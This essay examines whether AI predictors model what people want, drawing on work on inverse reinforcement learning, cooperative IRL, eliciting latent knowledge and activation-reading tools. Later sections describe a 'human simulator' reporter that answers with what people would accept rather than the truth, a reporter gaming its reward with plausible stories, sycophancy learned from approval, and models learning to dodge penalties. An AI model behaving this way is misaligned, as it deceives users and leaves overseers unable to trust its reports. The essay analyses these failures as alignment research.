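A predictor of people also has to predict what they say and write, and they talk about wants all the time. The woman leaving her office might text her husband that she wants to get home before the children are asleep. A model based only on how often she turns left wouldn't predict the message. Steiner's critic argued that if we think of people as rather complicated thermostats, we won't predict that one of them will write an essay claiming that they are. The critic thought that humans need the intentional stance to predict such behaviour, but accepted that an AI might not.

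Steiner replied that his model of several psychological parts could reproduce everything people say about wanting without any part that represents wanting. He is right that this is possible, because a model could learn the patterns in people's sentences about wants just as it learns the patterns in sentences about ghosts, without assuming that ghosts exist.

But what people say they want often matches what they then do, and a good predictor has to account for this. Suppose that at lunch the woman tells a colleague whether she is going to red or blue, and that her remark and her evening walk each match her goal 99 per cent of the time. The remark and the walk are now like Monday and Tuesday. If tiredness, hunger, habit and a dislike of rain explain why they agree, those parts must together determine her goal to within 0.16 bits. So even if Steiner is right that no single part represents wanting,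 we could still calculate what she wants from all of them together.

This depends on people's actions matching their words. A man may buy cigarettes every day while saying for years that he wants to stop smoking. We can't infer what he says from what he buys, so a single variable may not explain both. A predictor with limited compute might use one variable to predict what he says and another to predict what he buys.

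Wentworth and Lorell argue that because babies learn new words from a handful of examples, they must have mostly narrowed down the possible meanings before they hear the word. If this applies to "want", people form the concept from watching each other, and a machine that watches people might form it too. But babies have human brains and may find the concept easy because they want things themselves, so agreement among humans is weaker evidence about a predictor built differently.

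### When goals are worth storing

Whether a predictor on a budget keeps track of people's goals should depend partly on how many people it has to predict. Suppose it takes 900 bits to describe how to get from a destination and a map to a sensible route, and 100 bits to describe each person's destinations. A table of someone's habits takes 400 bits. If the two methods predict equally well, the costs in bits are:

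| People | Goals and a shared route planner | Separate tables of habits | Brain states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 400 | 10¹⁴ |
| 4 | 1,300 | 1,600 | 4 × 10¹⁴ |
| 10,000 | about 1 million | 4 million | 10¹⁸ |

A table of habits takes less storage than goals and a planner for one person, but goals take less for four or more people because everyone can share the planner. People also have some habits in common, so tables that stored shared habits only once would raise that number. If the predictor can observe everyone's brain at any time, it doesn't have to store the brain states, though it still has to process them.

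The planner also takes time to run. A predictor that forecasts the same commute every day might work out the route once and store it. It would then predict the commute from a table of habits instead of an agent hypothesis, and would need the commuter's goal again only when something changed.

Goals are often more useful than mechanical detail for coarse questions too, as in the chess game where knowing that the strong program's goal was to win was enough to predict the result. The same is true of questions about the distant future, provided the goal lasts. A goal like buying bread won't matter by tomorrow. Wentworth and Lorell describe systems in which, after enough steps, one part of the original state survives and the rest is scrambled. The surviving part is then approximately a natural latent between the start and the end. The exact pattern of activity in a medical student's brain tonight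 will be almost useless for predicting where she will be working in ten years, but her plan to become a surgeon will help. Her native language and where her family lives will help too, though those aren't goals.

By contrast, if the predictor only has to predict how one person's fingers will move in the next half second, and can easily record the neurons that control them, those recordings will probably be more useful than information about her goals. More computing power would let it extend this approach to longer periods and more people, including questions it could previously answer only by considering people's goals.

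Modelling goals isn't always the best way to predict many people at once, either. A predictor can estimate how many passengers will board the six o'clock train from last week's count, without considering what any of them wants, though it may need to consider their goals if the station closes.

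## A reward learner watches a person whose goals seem to change

A predictor can save effort by storing what each person wants, as long as the same description keeps working when the person's surroundings change. Charlie Steiner argued in 2019 that it often won't, and that humans fail to be agents in the same way that thermostats do. A thermostat seems to want the whole house to be at the temperature on its dial. But if somebody blocks the vents that lead upstairs, it doesn't try to unblock them, and it acts as if it only wanted the downstairs to be warm. We can find a description that covers both cases, but each case we add makes it more mechanical. Eventually we are saying that the thermostat wants to raise its output when the sensor's voltage is lower than the dial's, and we could just as well describe that mechanism without mentioning wants.

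Steiner thinks something similar is true of people, and uses himself as the example. In the environment of his ancestors, he would have behaved like someone who wanted fresh fruit and vegetables. When he has Doritos, he eats those instead, so we have to say that he wants food that tastes good. If someone pumped heroin into his brain, he would behave like someone who wanted more heroin, and we would need anatomy and chemistry to predict that. He uses these examples to support his view that no level of description is the true one, and concludes that a designer can't just tell a computer to assume that humans are agents and work out their values.

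### Fruit, Doritos and heroin

Steiner's examples show that a goal model can work in some surroundings and fail in others. They don't show that people have no goals, and he doesn't say they do. He told a critic that humans want things in the ordinary sense, because models that include wants are useful for predicting humans. Similarly, the design stance stops working on an alarm clock full of liquid helium, but that doesn't mean alarm clocks have no design.

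The steps in the argument also differ. Replacing "wants fruit" with "wants tasty food" gives a more general goal, which still predicts that Steiner will go to the shop when the cupboard is empty. Only the heroin example moves from goals to chemistry, and even there a goal remains useful, since people addicted to heroin often go to great lengths to get it, while the thermostat does nothing about its vents.

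Steiner is more convincing when he denies that any of these goals is the true one. Both goals predicted the same meals as long as fruit was the tastiest food around. Doritos made the predictions differ, but some later invention could show that "tasty food" also combines goals that predict different meals. In a comment on jbkjr's post about Dennett, Steiner added that the goals an observer infers depend partly on what the observer wants from the model. A doctor and a snack company might both predict the same man well with different accounts of what he wants.

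### Will the goal hold somewhere new?

Rohin Shah raised a related objection under the same post. He had in mind the fear that an AI system might do something catastrophic that nobody had seen it do before. He asked why we should expect the intentional stance to keep working in circumstances unlike any we have observed, even if it has predicted a system's behaviour well so far. He thought an answer would have to come from somewhere else, such as details of the system's mechanism or the kinds of behaviour its training tends to produce.

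jbkjr replied that we can require a goal model to predict new situations as well as old ones. To build a model that does, we would want it to match the real causes of the behaviour as closely as possible, so we would need assumptions about how the system thinks. On this view, those assumptions explain why the intentional stance works, but they don't replace it as an account of what we mean by an agent. Shah said he agreed with all of that.

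They therefore agree that past success isn't enough, and that we can use knowledge of the mechanism to judge how far to trust a goal. For an observer in Steiner's ancestral environment, "wants fruit" would have predicted behavior very well. A better observer, who knew how taste affects the brain, could have improved this agent hypothesis by predicting that it would fail once Doritos were available.

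Even an observer who knows the goal for certain may not be able to predict what happens somewhere new. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, give the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. The observer knows that the AI wants good outcomes, that it always does what it thinks best, and that it is right about what each treatment does for its usual patients. It then has to treat people who also take a drug that improves their blood pressure. Two models of how the treatments work fit everything seen so far but disagree about the new patients:

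| | Good outcomes with treatment A | Good outcomes with treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Usual patients, both models | 40% | 60% |
| New patients, first model | 20% | 80% |
| New patients, second model | 80% | 40% |

An AI will choose B if it believes the first model and A if it believes the second. The observer can't tell which model the AI has learned, because both would have led to the same past decisions. Bellot and colleagues show that past behaviour can sometimes rule out a decision, and that this is more likely if the new condition was already common among the old cases. An observer who could read the AI's beliefs from its internal workings would know which model it had learned.

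### Four explanations for a bag of Doritos

When a man who seemed to want fruit eats Doritos, his goal may have changed, or he may be pursuing the old one badly. Armstrong and Mindermann ask whether an observer could ever tell which in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). They divide a person into a reward and a planner. The reward gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1. The planner turns the reward into behaviour, and includes all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. The observer sees the behaviour and has to work out both the reward and the planner.

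Suppose the man can have Doritos or fruit, and he takes the Doritos. All these pairs predict that he will:

| Planner | Reward for Doritos | Reward for fruit |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the option with the higher reward | 1 | 0 |
| Picks the option with the lower reward | −1 | 0 |
| Picks Doritos, whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 |
| Halves any reward that comes a day late, then picks the higher | 0.5 | 0.8 |

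In the first row, he wants Doritos and gets them. The second reverses both the planner and the reward, so he hates Doritos and always does what he hates. In the third, he wants nothing, and the planner contains all of his behaviour. His friends would probably choose something like the fourth, in which he would be better off with fruit but gives too much weight to immediate pleasure.

The first three explanations can be extended to everything he will ever do. For the first, we give a reward of 1 to whatever he does in each situation and 0 to everything else. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward is compatible with any behaviour, because we can always choose a planner that ignores the reward.

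An assistant meant to help him couldn't avoid the problem by being cautious. If one snack is worth 1 to him and the other −1, choosing the wrong one leaves him 2 worse off than choosing the right one. Tossing a coin leaves him 1 worse off on average, and no other method guarantees a smaller average loss. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a more general theorem from earlier research that, whatever the assistant does, its loss under some possible reward is at least half the maximum possible loss.

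The fourth explanation also shows how a person's goals can seem to change when they haven't. Suppose the man has to order lunch ten days ahead and chooses fruit, but takes Doritos when the day comes. We could say that he wanted fruit then and wants Doritos now. But suppose that he divides every reward by one plus the number of days until it arrives, and that the benefit of the fruit comes a day after he eats it:

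| When he decides | Doritos | Fruit |
|---|---|---|
| Ten days ahead | 0.5 ÷ 11 = 0.045 | 0.8 ÷ 12 = 0.067 |
| On the day | 0.5 ÷ 1 = 0.5 | 0.8 ÷ 2 = 0.4 |

His rewards stay the same throughout, and the change of mind comes from the planner. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), a large body of behavioural research suggests people discount delays in roughly this way. Most inverse reinforcement learning instead assumes that a reward loses the same percentage of its value with each day of delay. Someone who discounted like that would never switch from fruit to Doritos merely because lunch was getting closer.

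Armstrong and Mindermann apply the same idea to people whose behaviour somebody else has altered. If someone injects Steiner with heroin, one explanation of his behaviour is that he is still perfectly rational and now wants heroin. Another is that he wants what he always wanted, but the drug has taken over his planner. Both explanations predict the same behaviour, so we can't tell from his behaviour whether his values have changed.

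### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

When several explanations fit equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by description length and argue that choosing the simplest explanation won't pick out the right pair here.

Suppose the shortest program for everything the man does takes a million bits. We can turn any planner and reward that fit him into a program for his behaviour by adding an instruction to run the planner on the reward. If that instruction takes 20 bits, no pair that fits can be shorter than 999,980 bits, or it would give us a shorter program for his behaviour. We can also turn the shortest program into any of the first three explanations by adding very little. We can label the whole program "planner" and add a reward of zero, or label it "reward" and add an instruction to choose the highest number (with or without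 two minus signs). If each of these additions also takes 20 bits, all three explanations are within 40 bits of the shortest possible pair.

Two minus signs will also turn any sensible explanation into one with the opposite values and about the same length.

This result, like the comparison of agents and devices, depends on the programming language, which must be able to do these conversions in few bits. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude languages that can't do this, calling them unreasonable, but they acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable. A difference of a few bits could still matter, but simplicity doesn't reliably favour the right sign, because a program that minimises costs isn't longer than one that maximises rewards.

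They also argue that the explanation we would consider reasonable is much longer than the degenerate ones. They offer this as a conjecture, since a definition of "reasonable" precise enough for a proof would nearly solve the problem. One reason they give is that human biases are intricate. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and a full account would have to explain why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Our judgements about what is rational also vary between cultures, and some people change theirs when they hear an argument. A particular judgement about which of the man's choices were mistakes therefore contains information that his behaviour doesn't.

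This second half of the argument is less convincing than the first. If people's brains contain something like a reward and a planner, the shortest program for the man's behaviour might use both, and the reasonable explanation could be about as short as the others. But it couldn't be much shorter, so a preference for simplicity would at best leave them tied. Penalising computing time doesn't change this, because the planner with zero reward takes no longer to compute than the behaviour itself.

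That planner is a device hypothesis in Orseau and colleagues' sense, since the zero adds nothing to it. A predictor could describe the man this way and forecast everything he does without having any information about his values as such. Some part of its program might still respond to his tastes, but we couldn't tell from the accuracy of its forecasts which parts were his values and which were his weaknesses. More data wouldn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows what the man would do in every situation.

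### What we can learn if we assume a planner

Researchers usually avoid this problem by assuming a planner. In the most common version, people choose better options more often, as in the formula for choices between gambles. Even if that assumption is exactly right, several rewards may fit the same behaviour. Some differences between them are harmless. For example, adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change which option is best.

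Other differences matter more. Suppose a woman walks from her office to a bridge and then home, where she gets a reward of 1. We would see the same behaviour if she got 0.6 for the walk to the bridge and 0.4 for the walk home, as long as walking back from the bridge to the office cost her 0.6. The rewards on every complete route home would still add up to 1, and those for going to the bridge and back would still add up to 0. Researchers call this potential shaping. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), behaviour in a fixed environment doesn't resolve this ambiguity "regardless of how rich the data is". *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to much more general kinds of situations and actions.

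The learner can make wrong predictions once the environment changes. Suppose roadworks turn the street towards the bridge into a loop that leads back to the office. A learner that had recorded a reward of 0.6 for setting off down that street would predict that the woman will keep walking the loop, collecting 0.6 each time. Watching her for one evening after the change would correct the mistake. Skalse and Abate note that combining information from several environments can reduce this kind of ambiguity, so more data does help here.

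The assumed planner will also be wrong to some extent. Skalse and Abate think we can never realistically expect an error-free model of human behaviour, and that what matters is whether a small error in the model leads to a small error in the inferred reward.

A learner that misjudges how consistent a person is can sometimes still infer what he prefers. Suppose a man picks Doritos over fruit 90 per cent of the time, with odds that grow exponentially with the difference in reward. The learner infers a difference of 2.2 if it assumes one level of consistency, and 1.1 if it assumes he is twice as consistent, but in both cases it infers that he prefers Doritos. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers people who are noisier than the learner assumes, or slightly mistaken about what they are trying to do, and finds that the resulting loss grows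 with the square of the mismatch. But this result assumes that a reward close to the true one explains the person's behaviour, so it doesn't cover more serious errors.

The results are worse for errors in general. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) summarises earlier research which found that a wrong model of behaviour almost always led to a wrong reward, and that arbitrarily small errors in the model could produce almost arbitrarily large errors in the reward. The formula for noisy choices makes this easier to believe. If a man would walk across a motorway one time in a million, the formula puts the reward for crossing about 13.8 below the reward for taking the footbridge. If another man would do it one time in a billion, the difference is about 20.7. Nobody could distinguish the two men by watching them, but the learner would reach very different conclusions about how much each dislikes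 crossing the motorway.

The learner may also be wrong without any sign of it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that a reward inferred with the wrong model of behaviour is still well defined, but may not be the person's own. A learner that assumed ordinary discounting might watch the man order fruit in advance and then eat Doritos, and infer that he was nearly indifferent between them.

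### The gambler who overlooks his losses

*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that a learner sometimes can't discover a person's biases from behaviour, even in a very simple setting. A gambler chooses repeatedly among several slot machines and learns from what he thinks happened. Suppose he mistakes half of his losses for wins. A machine that pays out 20 per cent of the time then seems to him to pay out 60 per cent of the time, and he treats it exactly as an unbiased gambler would treat one that really pays out 60 per cent. An observer who sees only which machines he picks can't distinguish biased gamblers on bad machines from unbiased gamblers on good ones. The classifiers that Biechy and colleagues trained to do this were right 50 per cent of the time in simulations of up to 800 choices.

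Intervening can help detect a different bias. Suppose the gambler overlooks losses more often the surer he is that a machine is good. If the observer makes his favourite machine stop paying, an unbiased gambler will soon leave it, while the biased one stays. In the simulations, it took 16 rounds to separate the two types almost completely if the observer forced the gambler to keep playing, and 27 if the gambler could choose freely. But Biechy and colleagues say that even 16 failures in a row would be far too disruptive for real users, and that observers shouldn't be allowed to fabricate outcomes at all. The test also fails for a gambler who always notices his losses but overlooks a fixed share of his wins, because he sees a forced loss just as an unbiased gambler would.

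These limits apply to observers with little access. In the same simulations, an observer who could see the payouts learned which gamblers were biased. A predictor with a brain scan might also see the gambler's brain register a loss as a win. It would still have to decide whether the gambler was making a mistake or enjoyed losing narrowly, which is again the problem of separating the planner from the reward.

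### Assumptions that observation can't supply

Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that learning what people want is hopeless. They say that the learner needs "normative assumptions", by which they mean assumptions about which rewards are likely, or about what counts as roughly rational, that it can't get from observation alone. People must already share some of these, because we judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time and often agree. (Stich's idea that we understand other people by comparing them with ourselves could explain why.)

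The assumption that people choose sensibly is crude, and it is much less plausible for heroin use than for driving to work, but it is enough for some purposes. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a project that assumed travellers choose sensible routes and inferred their preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips. The routes it recommended were 16 to 24 per cent better by the project's measure. Economists make similar assumptions to predict the effects of policies that nobody has tried. One group used the behaviour of Danish car owners under very high taxes on new cars to predict what would happen if the government cut those taxes and raised the tax on petrol. A model that only summarised past behaviour couldn't have made this prediction, because the taxes had hardly changed before.

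*Supervised Reward Inference* proposes learning the connection between behaviour and reward from examples instead of assuming it. This could capture biases that nobody has thought to include. But somebody has to supply the rewards for the training examples, and for real people that means deciding what they wanted, so the examples still depend on normative assumptions.

Another option is to ask people what they want. In Steiner's discussion, one commenter objected that humans, unlike thermostats, can introspect on their desires. Steiner replied that introspection is good at producing statements but much worse at producing a consistent ranking of possible worlds. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people's assessments of their own values can depend on something as trivial as the order of the questions. A planner with zero reward could also predict the man's statements, and so could Steiner's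 model of several psychological parts. We can use what he says as evidence of what he wants only if we assume that he is better at reporting his values than at acting on them.

That is often a reasonable assumption, and some researchers build it into their methods. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes a robot that learns a task from a person's demonstrations. A person who ignores some feature of the task may not care about it or may not have been thinking about it. The researchers ask for more demonstrations with attention to that feature. The robot then treats the person as more reliable about the feature, while assuming that the underlying reward hasn't changed. This is the same kind of choice as deciding that the man's order ten days ahead reflects his values better than what he eats on the day.

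The remaining source of evidence is the brain. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, and only a pair of tens in Bob's hand would beat it, but Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. Perhaps she wants money and calls because she has worked out from the cards that Bob probably can't beat her. Or perhaps she wants to seduce Bob by letting him win a lot of money, and calls because she has concluded from his confidence that he has the tens. The two rewards are exact opposites in this hand, but both lead her to call.

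Suppose we can read the program Alice is running. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. The programs give the same output here, but we would have little doubt about what Alice wanted in each case. An observer with mechanistic access has this advantage, because a brain that worked out the best option and then chose the worst would look different inside from one that chose the best.

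Reading the program this way is easy because its variables have names such as "P_win". Armstrong and Mindermann point out that we also have to be confident the names mean what they seem to. Neurons don't have names, so an observer with a complete scan of Alice's brain would first have to work out which activity represented her estimate of the odds and which represented her wish to win or lose.

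## An AI that has to act on what a person wants

Even if an observer found the brain activity that goes with a woman's wanting a strawberry, an AI built to help her would still have to work out what counts as giving her one. Its best model of the world might track molecules, or use concepts no human has thought of, with no variable for wanting anything.

Steiner argued in 2019 that it wouldn't work to leave this native ontology as it is and add a rule that one object in it, the woman, is an agent with desires.

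### Eating and strawberries

The rule requires the AI to state the woman's goal in terms of molecules, but she doesn't want any particular arrangement of molecules. She would be just as happy with a different strawberry, but not with the same one delivered to her stomach through a tube. By "eating" she means biting, tasting and swallowing, and by "strawberry" she means something that people pick, buy and put on cakes. So an AI that describes her as wanting something also has to describe what she wants at a human level, and then do the same for the shop that sells it and the money she pays with.

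Steiner says in *The AI is the model*, using the example of going to the gym, that "abstraction is contagious". He compares this to the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's idea of an umwelt, the world as a particular animal models it. A tick's umwelt consists mostly of things to climb and warm mammals, which it recognises by smell and temperature. To understand the woman's wish, the AI needs to model both her and her umwelt.

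The AI might try to do the translation just once, by scoring every possible history of the world for how well it satisfies her. It would have to score histories rather than single moments, because a strawberry in her stomach at noon could have got there without her eating it. Steiner thinks this list of scores would be far too big to build or use. Even if histories differed in only 300 yes-or-no details, the AI would need about 10⁹⁰ scores. The AI's planner would therefore have to keep using the human-level model.

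Training this model to predict as accurately as possible also risks removing the person's wants from it. Suppose it starts with "she wants a strawberry, so she'll go to the fridge". Training might then add that she usually goes at four o'clock, that she goes sooner if lunch was small, and eventually which neurons fire before she stands up. Each addition improves the predictions and leaves less for the want to explain. The AI's native ontology, which has no wants in it, is by definition its most accurate model, so training another model for accuracy pushes it towards that ontology.

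This shows that a predictor can be accurate without the concept of wanting. It doesn't show that accuracy always removes the concept, since the network that learned to represent other agents' subgoals was trained only to predict.

### A game with the right player

One well-known proposal has the AI learn the woman's wishes while helping her. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game in which a human and a robot are both rewarded according to the human's reward function, but only the human knows what it is. The robot starts with a probability for each possible reward function and updates these probabilities as it watches her act. It doesn't take on her desires as its own, so if she wants coffee in the morning, the robot should want her to have coffee rather than want coffee itself.

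The shared reward gives her a reason to teach the robot what she likes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with paperclips and staples, but the same example can be given with fruit. Suppose a strawberry is worth 0.52 to the woman and a plum 0.48, and the robot starts out thinking that any split of 1 between them is equally likely. She picks two pieces of fruit, and then the robot picks 90 strawberries, 90 plums or 50 of each. If she picks two strawberries, which she likes best, the robot will estimate a strawberry's value at 0.75 and pick 90 of them, which are worth 46.8 to her. If she picks one of each, it will infer that she likes them about equally and pick 50 of each, which are worth 50 to her. She loses 0.04 on her own fruit and gains 3.2 on the robot's.

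Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a much faster way to solve such games that doesn't require the human to be rational. But the robot still needs some account of how a person's wants lead to her actions, and still has to know who the other player is.

Steiner thinks a powerful AI could get that last part wrong. Suppose the robot hears the word "strawberry" through a microphone. The causes of that sound include the woman, an advert she saw ten minutes earlier and the supermarket that paid for the advert. Strictly speaking, the whole universe produces the robot's inputs. A simple robot can only explain what it hears as the behaviour of a simple agent, and its designer can make sure that this agent is roughly the size of a person. A more powerful robot might find that the woman and the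 supermarket together explain the sounds better than she does alone. It might then start cooperating with both, and bring her a great many strawberries. To avoid this, the AI has to pick out a human-sized agent even when a larger part of the world would predict its inputs better.

### A translator and a mimic

Perhaps the AI's predictive model already contains enough information to determine what the woman wants, and we only need a way to extract it. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), studies a general version of this problem. It describes an AI that guards a diamond by predicting what a camera will show after each possible plan. A plan that keeps the diamond safe and one that replaces it with a fake may lead to the same picture. The predictor must have used the difference between the plans to work out what the camera would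 show, but its output doesn't reveal that difference.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* considers adding a "reporter", an extra part of the network that answers questions using the predictor's internal state. People would train it on cases where they were sure of the answer and hope that it also answered harder questions honestly. But training could produce either a direct translator, which converts the predictor's information into human terms, or a human simulator, which works out what a person would conclude from the video and gives that as its answer.

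Suppose we ask both reporters whether the woman wants a strawberry:

| What happens | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| She takes one from her own fridge | yes | yes |
| She pushes the bowl away in disgust | no | no |
| She accepts one to please her host | no | yes |
| She would love the last one but leaves it for her son | yes | no |

If the training cases are all like the first two, both reporters get perfect scores. If some are like the third and the people labelling them are fooled, the human simulator scores better.

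This problem is harder if the AI's native ontology has no concept of wants. Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that makes long-term forecasts from alien principles about memes and sociology, without referring to any individual's beliefs or preferences. It should still be able to predict what people will say, which is most of what a human simulator needs. But a translator would have to reconstruct the woman's wishes from variables with no obvious connection to her.

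We could try to favour the translator by penalising complicated reporters, because a human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason. Suppose that model takes 10 million bits. A translator might take only 10,000 bits if the predictor used a few psychological variables, but 10 billion if it tracked molecules, and then the penalty would favour the simulator. Penalising computing time is more promising, since a translator can reuse work the predictor has already done, but Christiano and colleagues think a large enough predictor could make that fail too.

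The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, on a contest for solutions, discusses rewarding reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's state. A bad reporter could get this reward by using that state as a random number to choose among the stories a human would find plausible. It would then sometimes report that the woman had accepted the strawberry out of politeness, whether or not she had.

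Even with a complete solution, we might not know what she wants. Christiano and colleagues restrict the problem to questions with unambiguous answers, and set aside the incoherence of human values and the definition of agency. If an AI makes a strawberry from scratch, for example, they don't require the reporter to determine whether it is "really" a strawberry, but they do want it to distinguish a strawberry that grew on a plant from one that came about in a way people wouldn't understand.

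They hope to postpone questions about what people want. The AI would keep the woman safe while she chose which of her possible near-future selves to trust with the decision. That self would then choose the next, and so on. This seems reasonable for deciding what should happen to distant galaxies. But if she wants a strawberry this afternoon, the AI has to act on a guess about her wishes before her wiser selves exist.

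### Reading wants out of a network

In 2021, Christiano gave a 25 per cent chance of major progress on eliciting latent knowledge within a year. Researchers have since made practical progress on trained networks, but in 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, still listed the problem among the alignment tasks that are hard to supervise.

Some of the early work used probes. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites 2022 research that found, without labelled examples, directions in a network's activity that correspond to whether a statement is true. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models* (2023) looked for patterns that indicate the truth even when the model's output is false. Newer methods produce sentences. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes language models that take another model's internal activity as input and answer questions about it, and these are quite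 close to ARC's reporter.

Training an oracle requires questions with known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues avoid this requirement in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026) by training two networks together. One describes a pattern of activity in English, and the other tries to reconstruct the pattern from the description alone. A description earns a higher reward when the reconstruction is more accurate. The reconstructions captured 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the original activity.

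The descriptions sometimes showed what a model had inferred about its user. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally answered English messages in Russian, and the descriptions suggested that it represented the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data, where someone had translated the prompts into English but not the replies. A similar tool might show that an assistant had inferred that the woman wanted a strawberry only out of politeness.

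But the descriptions also contain false details. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Chen (2026) found that training made the descriptions more useful for predicting the model's behaviour but also added more unsupported claims. Chen proposed a training method that slows the growth of such claims. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes an earlier system whose descriptions picked out the right activity from 1,000 candidates 95.7 per cent of the time, although simple probes were better at classifying the same activity. Both results are possible because a description such as "a woman in a kitchen, looking at a bowl of strawberries" could be enough to identify a pattern of activity without including whether she wants one.

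According to the same paper, earlier research found that systems of this kind often report their own knowledge rather than the other model's. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) studies another failure, in which an oracle doesn't report a concept that is present in the activity. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests for knowledge that a model can't state or withholds, for example by identifying an essay writer's native language from the model's activity as it reads the English text.

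*two challenges for elk* raises the problem of distinguishing a system's beliefs from its other representations. A network might represent "she wants a strawberry" because it has concluded that she does, or only because it is representing what her husband thinks.

These methods suit predictors that learned from human writing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues start both networks as copies of the language model they are studying, then train them on summaries in English. A predictor trained only on molecular data would have no English to start from. So the method works best on systems trained on many sentences about wanting things, which are the systems least likely to lack the concept of wanting.

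ARC now has a more ambitious plan to find mechanistic explanations of why networks behave as they do and use them to predict what the networks will do in new situations. In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's executive director estimates about a 10 per cent chance that the plan will achieve its most ambitious goals before AI makes the researchers' work obsolete.

### A second model, or a weaker one

Designers could give the AI a separate model of people, learned from how people describe each other, instead of decoding the native ontology. Steiner favours something like this. He thinks the AI should copy how humans understand humans rather than find its own efficient way, because several different psychologies could be equally efficient. People's psychological theories have changed over the centuries, and a medieval physician might have explained the woman's craving by an imbalance of humours.

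Such a model would describe strawberries and eating in the right terms, but it would often be wrong. Suppose it predicts that the woman will enjoy the strawberry in the fridge, while the AI's best model predicts from the chemistry that the fruit will make her ill. The planner should use both predictions, but to do that it has to match the strawberry in one model to the strawberry in the other, so some of the translation problem remains.

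Letting the more accurate model correct the human one is also dangerous. Christiano and colleagues discuss a proposal to search for the change to people's picture of the world that would most improve their predictions. The researchers had hoped that familiar concepts such as "diamond" would survive, but they warn that the picture that predicts best might include none of them. This is essentially Steiner's objection to training for accuracy.

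Steiner also asks whether you would trust an AI with such a model of you to design a completely new environment it thought you would love. People's descriptions of each other work well for familiar things like strawberries, but they may be a poor guide to things nobody has ever experienced.

Another approach is to limit the predictor's level of detail or computing power, so that it has to summarise people instead of simulating them. Results on natural latents give some reason to expect these summaries to include what each person wants.

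But a limited predictor can also make forecasts without modeling what people want, as when it predicts the number of passengers on a train from last week's count. Christiano and colleagues' forecaster, which uses a theory of memes, does this in a more sophisticated way. A designer would have to find limits under which the predictor still modeled individual people and their goals.

Weakening the predictor also has drawbacks, because it might miss the bacteria on the strawberry and a competitor might build a stronger one. ARC therefore looks for methods that take only slightly more computing than training the same system without safeguards.

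### Asking her

The simplest solution is for the woman to say "I'd like a strawberry". Current AI assistants can act on that without anyone settling whether she is an agent or a device. They learn from enormous amounts of human text, in which "eat" and "strawberry" have their human meanings, and developers then train them on people's judgements of their answers. In 2019, Steiner planned to examine whether asking GPT-2, an early language model, "What does the human want?" could solve AI safety. Asking a language model now works well, at least for simple requests like the woman's.

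*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) argues that training on approval rewards outputs for their effect on the people judging them, and so encourages models to steer people instead of answering honestly. The paper gives sycophancy as an example, where a model validates whatever the user already believes. If the woman came out in a rash last time and hopes it was a coincidence, such a model might agree with her. Like the human simulator, it has learned what people will accept, which isn't always the truth or what they would want if they knew the truth.

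*Returning to ARC* says that modern AI systems are not aligned with human intent, and warns that penalising bad behaviour may teach a model to avoid the penalty rather than the behaviour. But the post gives only a 20 to 30 per cent chance that existing alignment and control methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. Learning from what people say may therefore work fairly well, if developers also check whether the model is telling people what they want to hear.

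### "I want a strawberry" as evidence

In Scientist AI, a design proposed by Bengio and colleagues, a predictor would treat the woman's words as something to explain. Before training, a step called contextualisation would label most text as communication, so her words would appear as "At 3 p.m. the woman said that she wanted a strawberry." The statement "the woman wants a strawberry" would be a separate hypothesis about the world. The predictor would learn to estimate the probability of such hypotheses without imitating the people who express them.

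Suppose the woman wants a strawberry on one afternoon in five. At home, she says so half the time when she wants one and one time in a hundred when she doesn't. If she says it, the probability that she wants one is

(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.01) ≈ 0.93

At a party, the host offers her a strawberry. She accepts 95 per cent of the time if she wants it and 60 per cent of the time if she doesn't. If she accepts, the probability is

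(0.2 × 0.95) / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.6) ≈ 0.28

An assistant that took her at her word would treat the two cases alike, and a reporter that imitated a naive observer would answer yes in both.

The predictor would only estimate the risks of actions proposed by separate software. The system would block an action that raised the log-odds of harm too much compared with doing nothing. If a strawberry raised the woman's chance of an allergic reaction from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, the log-odds would rise by about 4.6. *AI Safety* (2026) argues that such a predictor would still need independent verification and operational controls.

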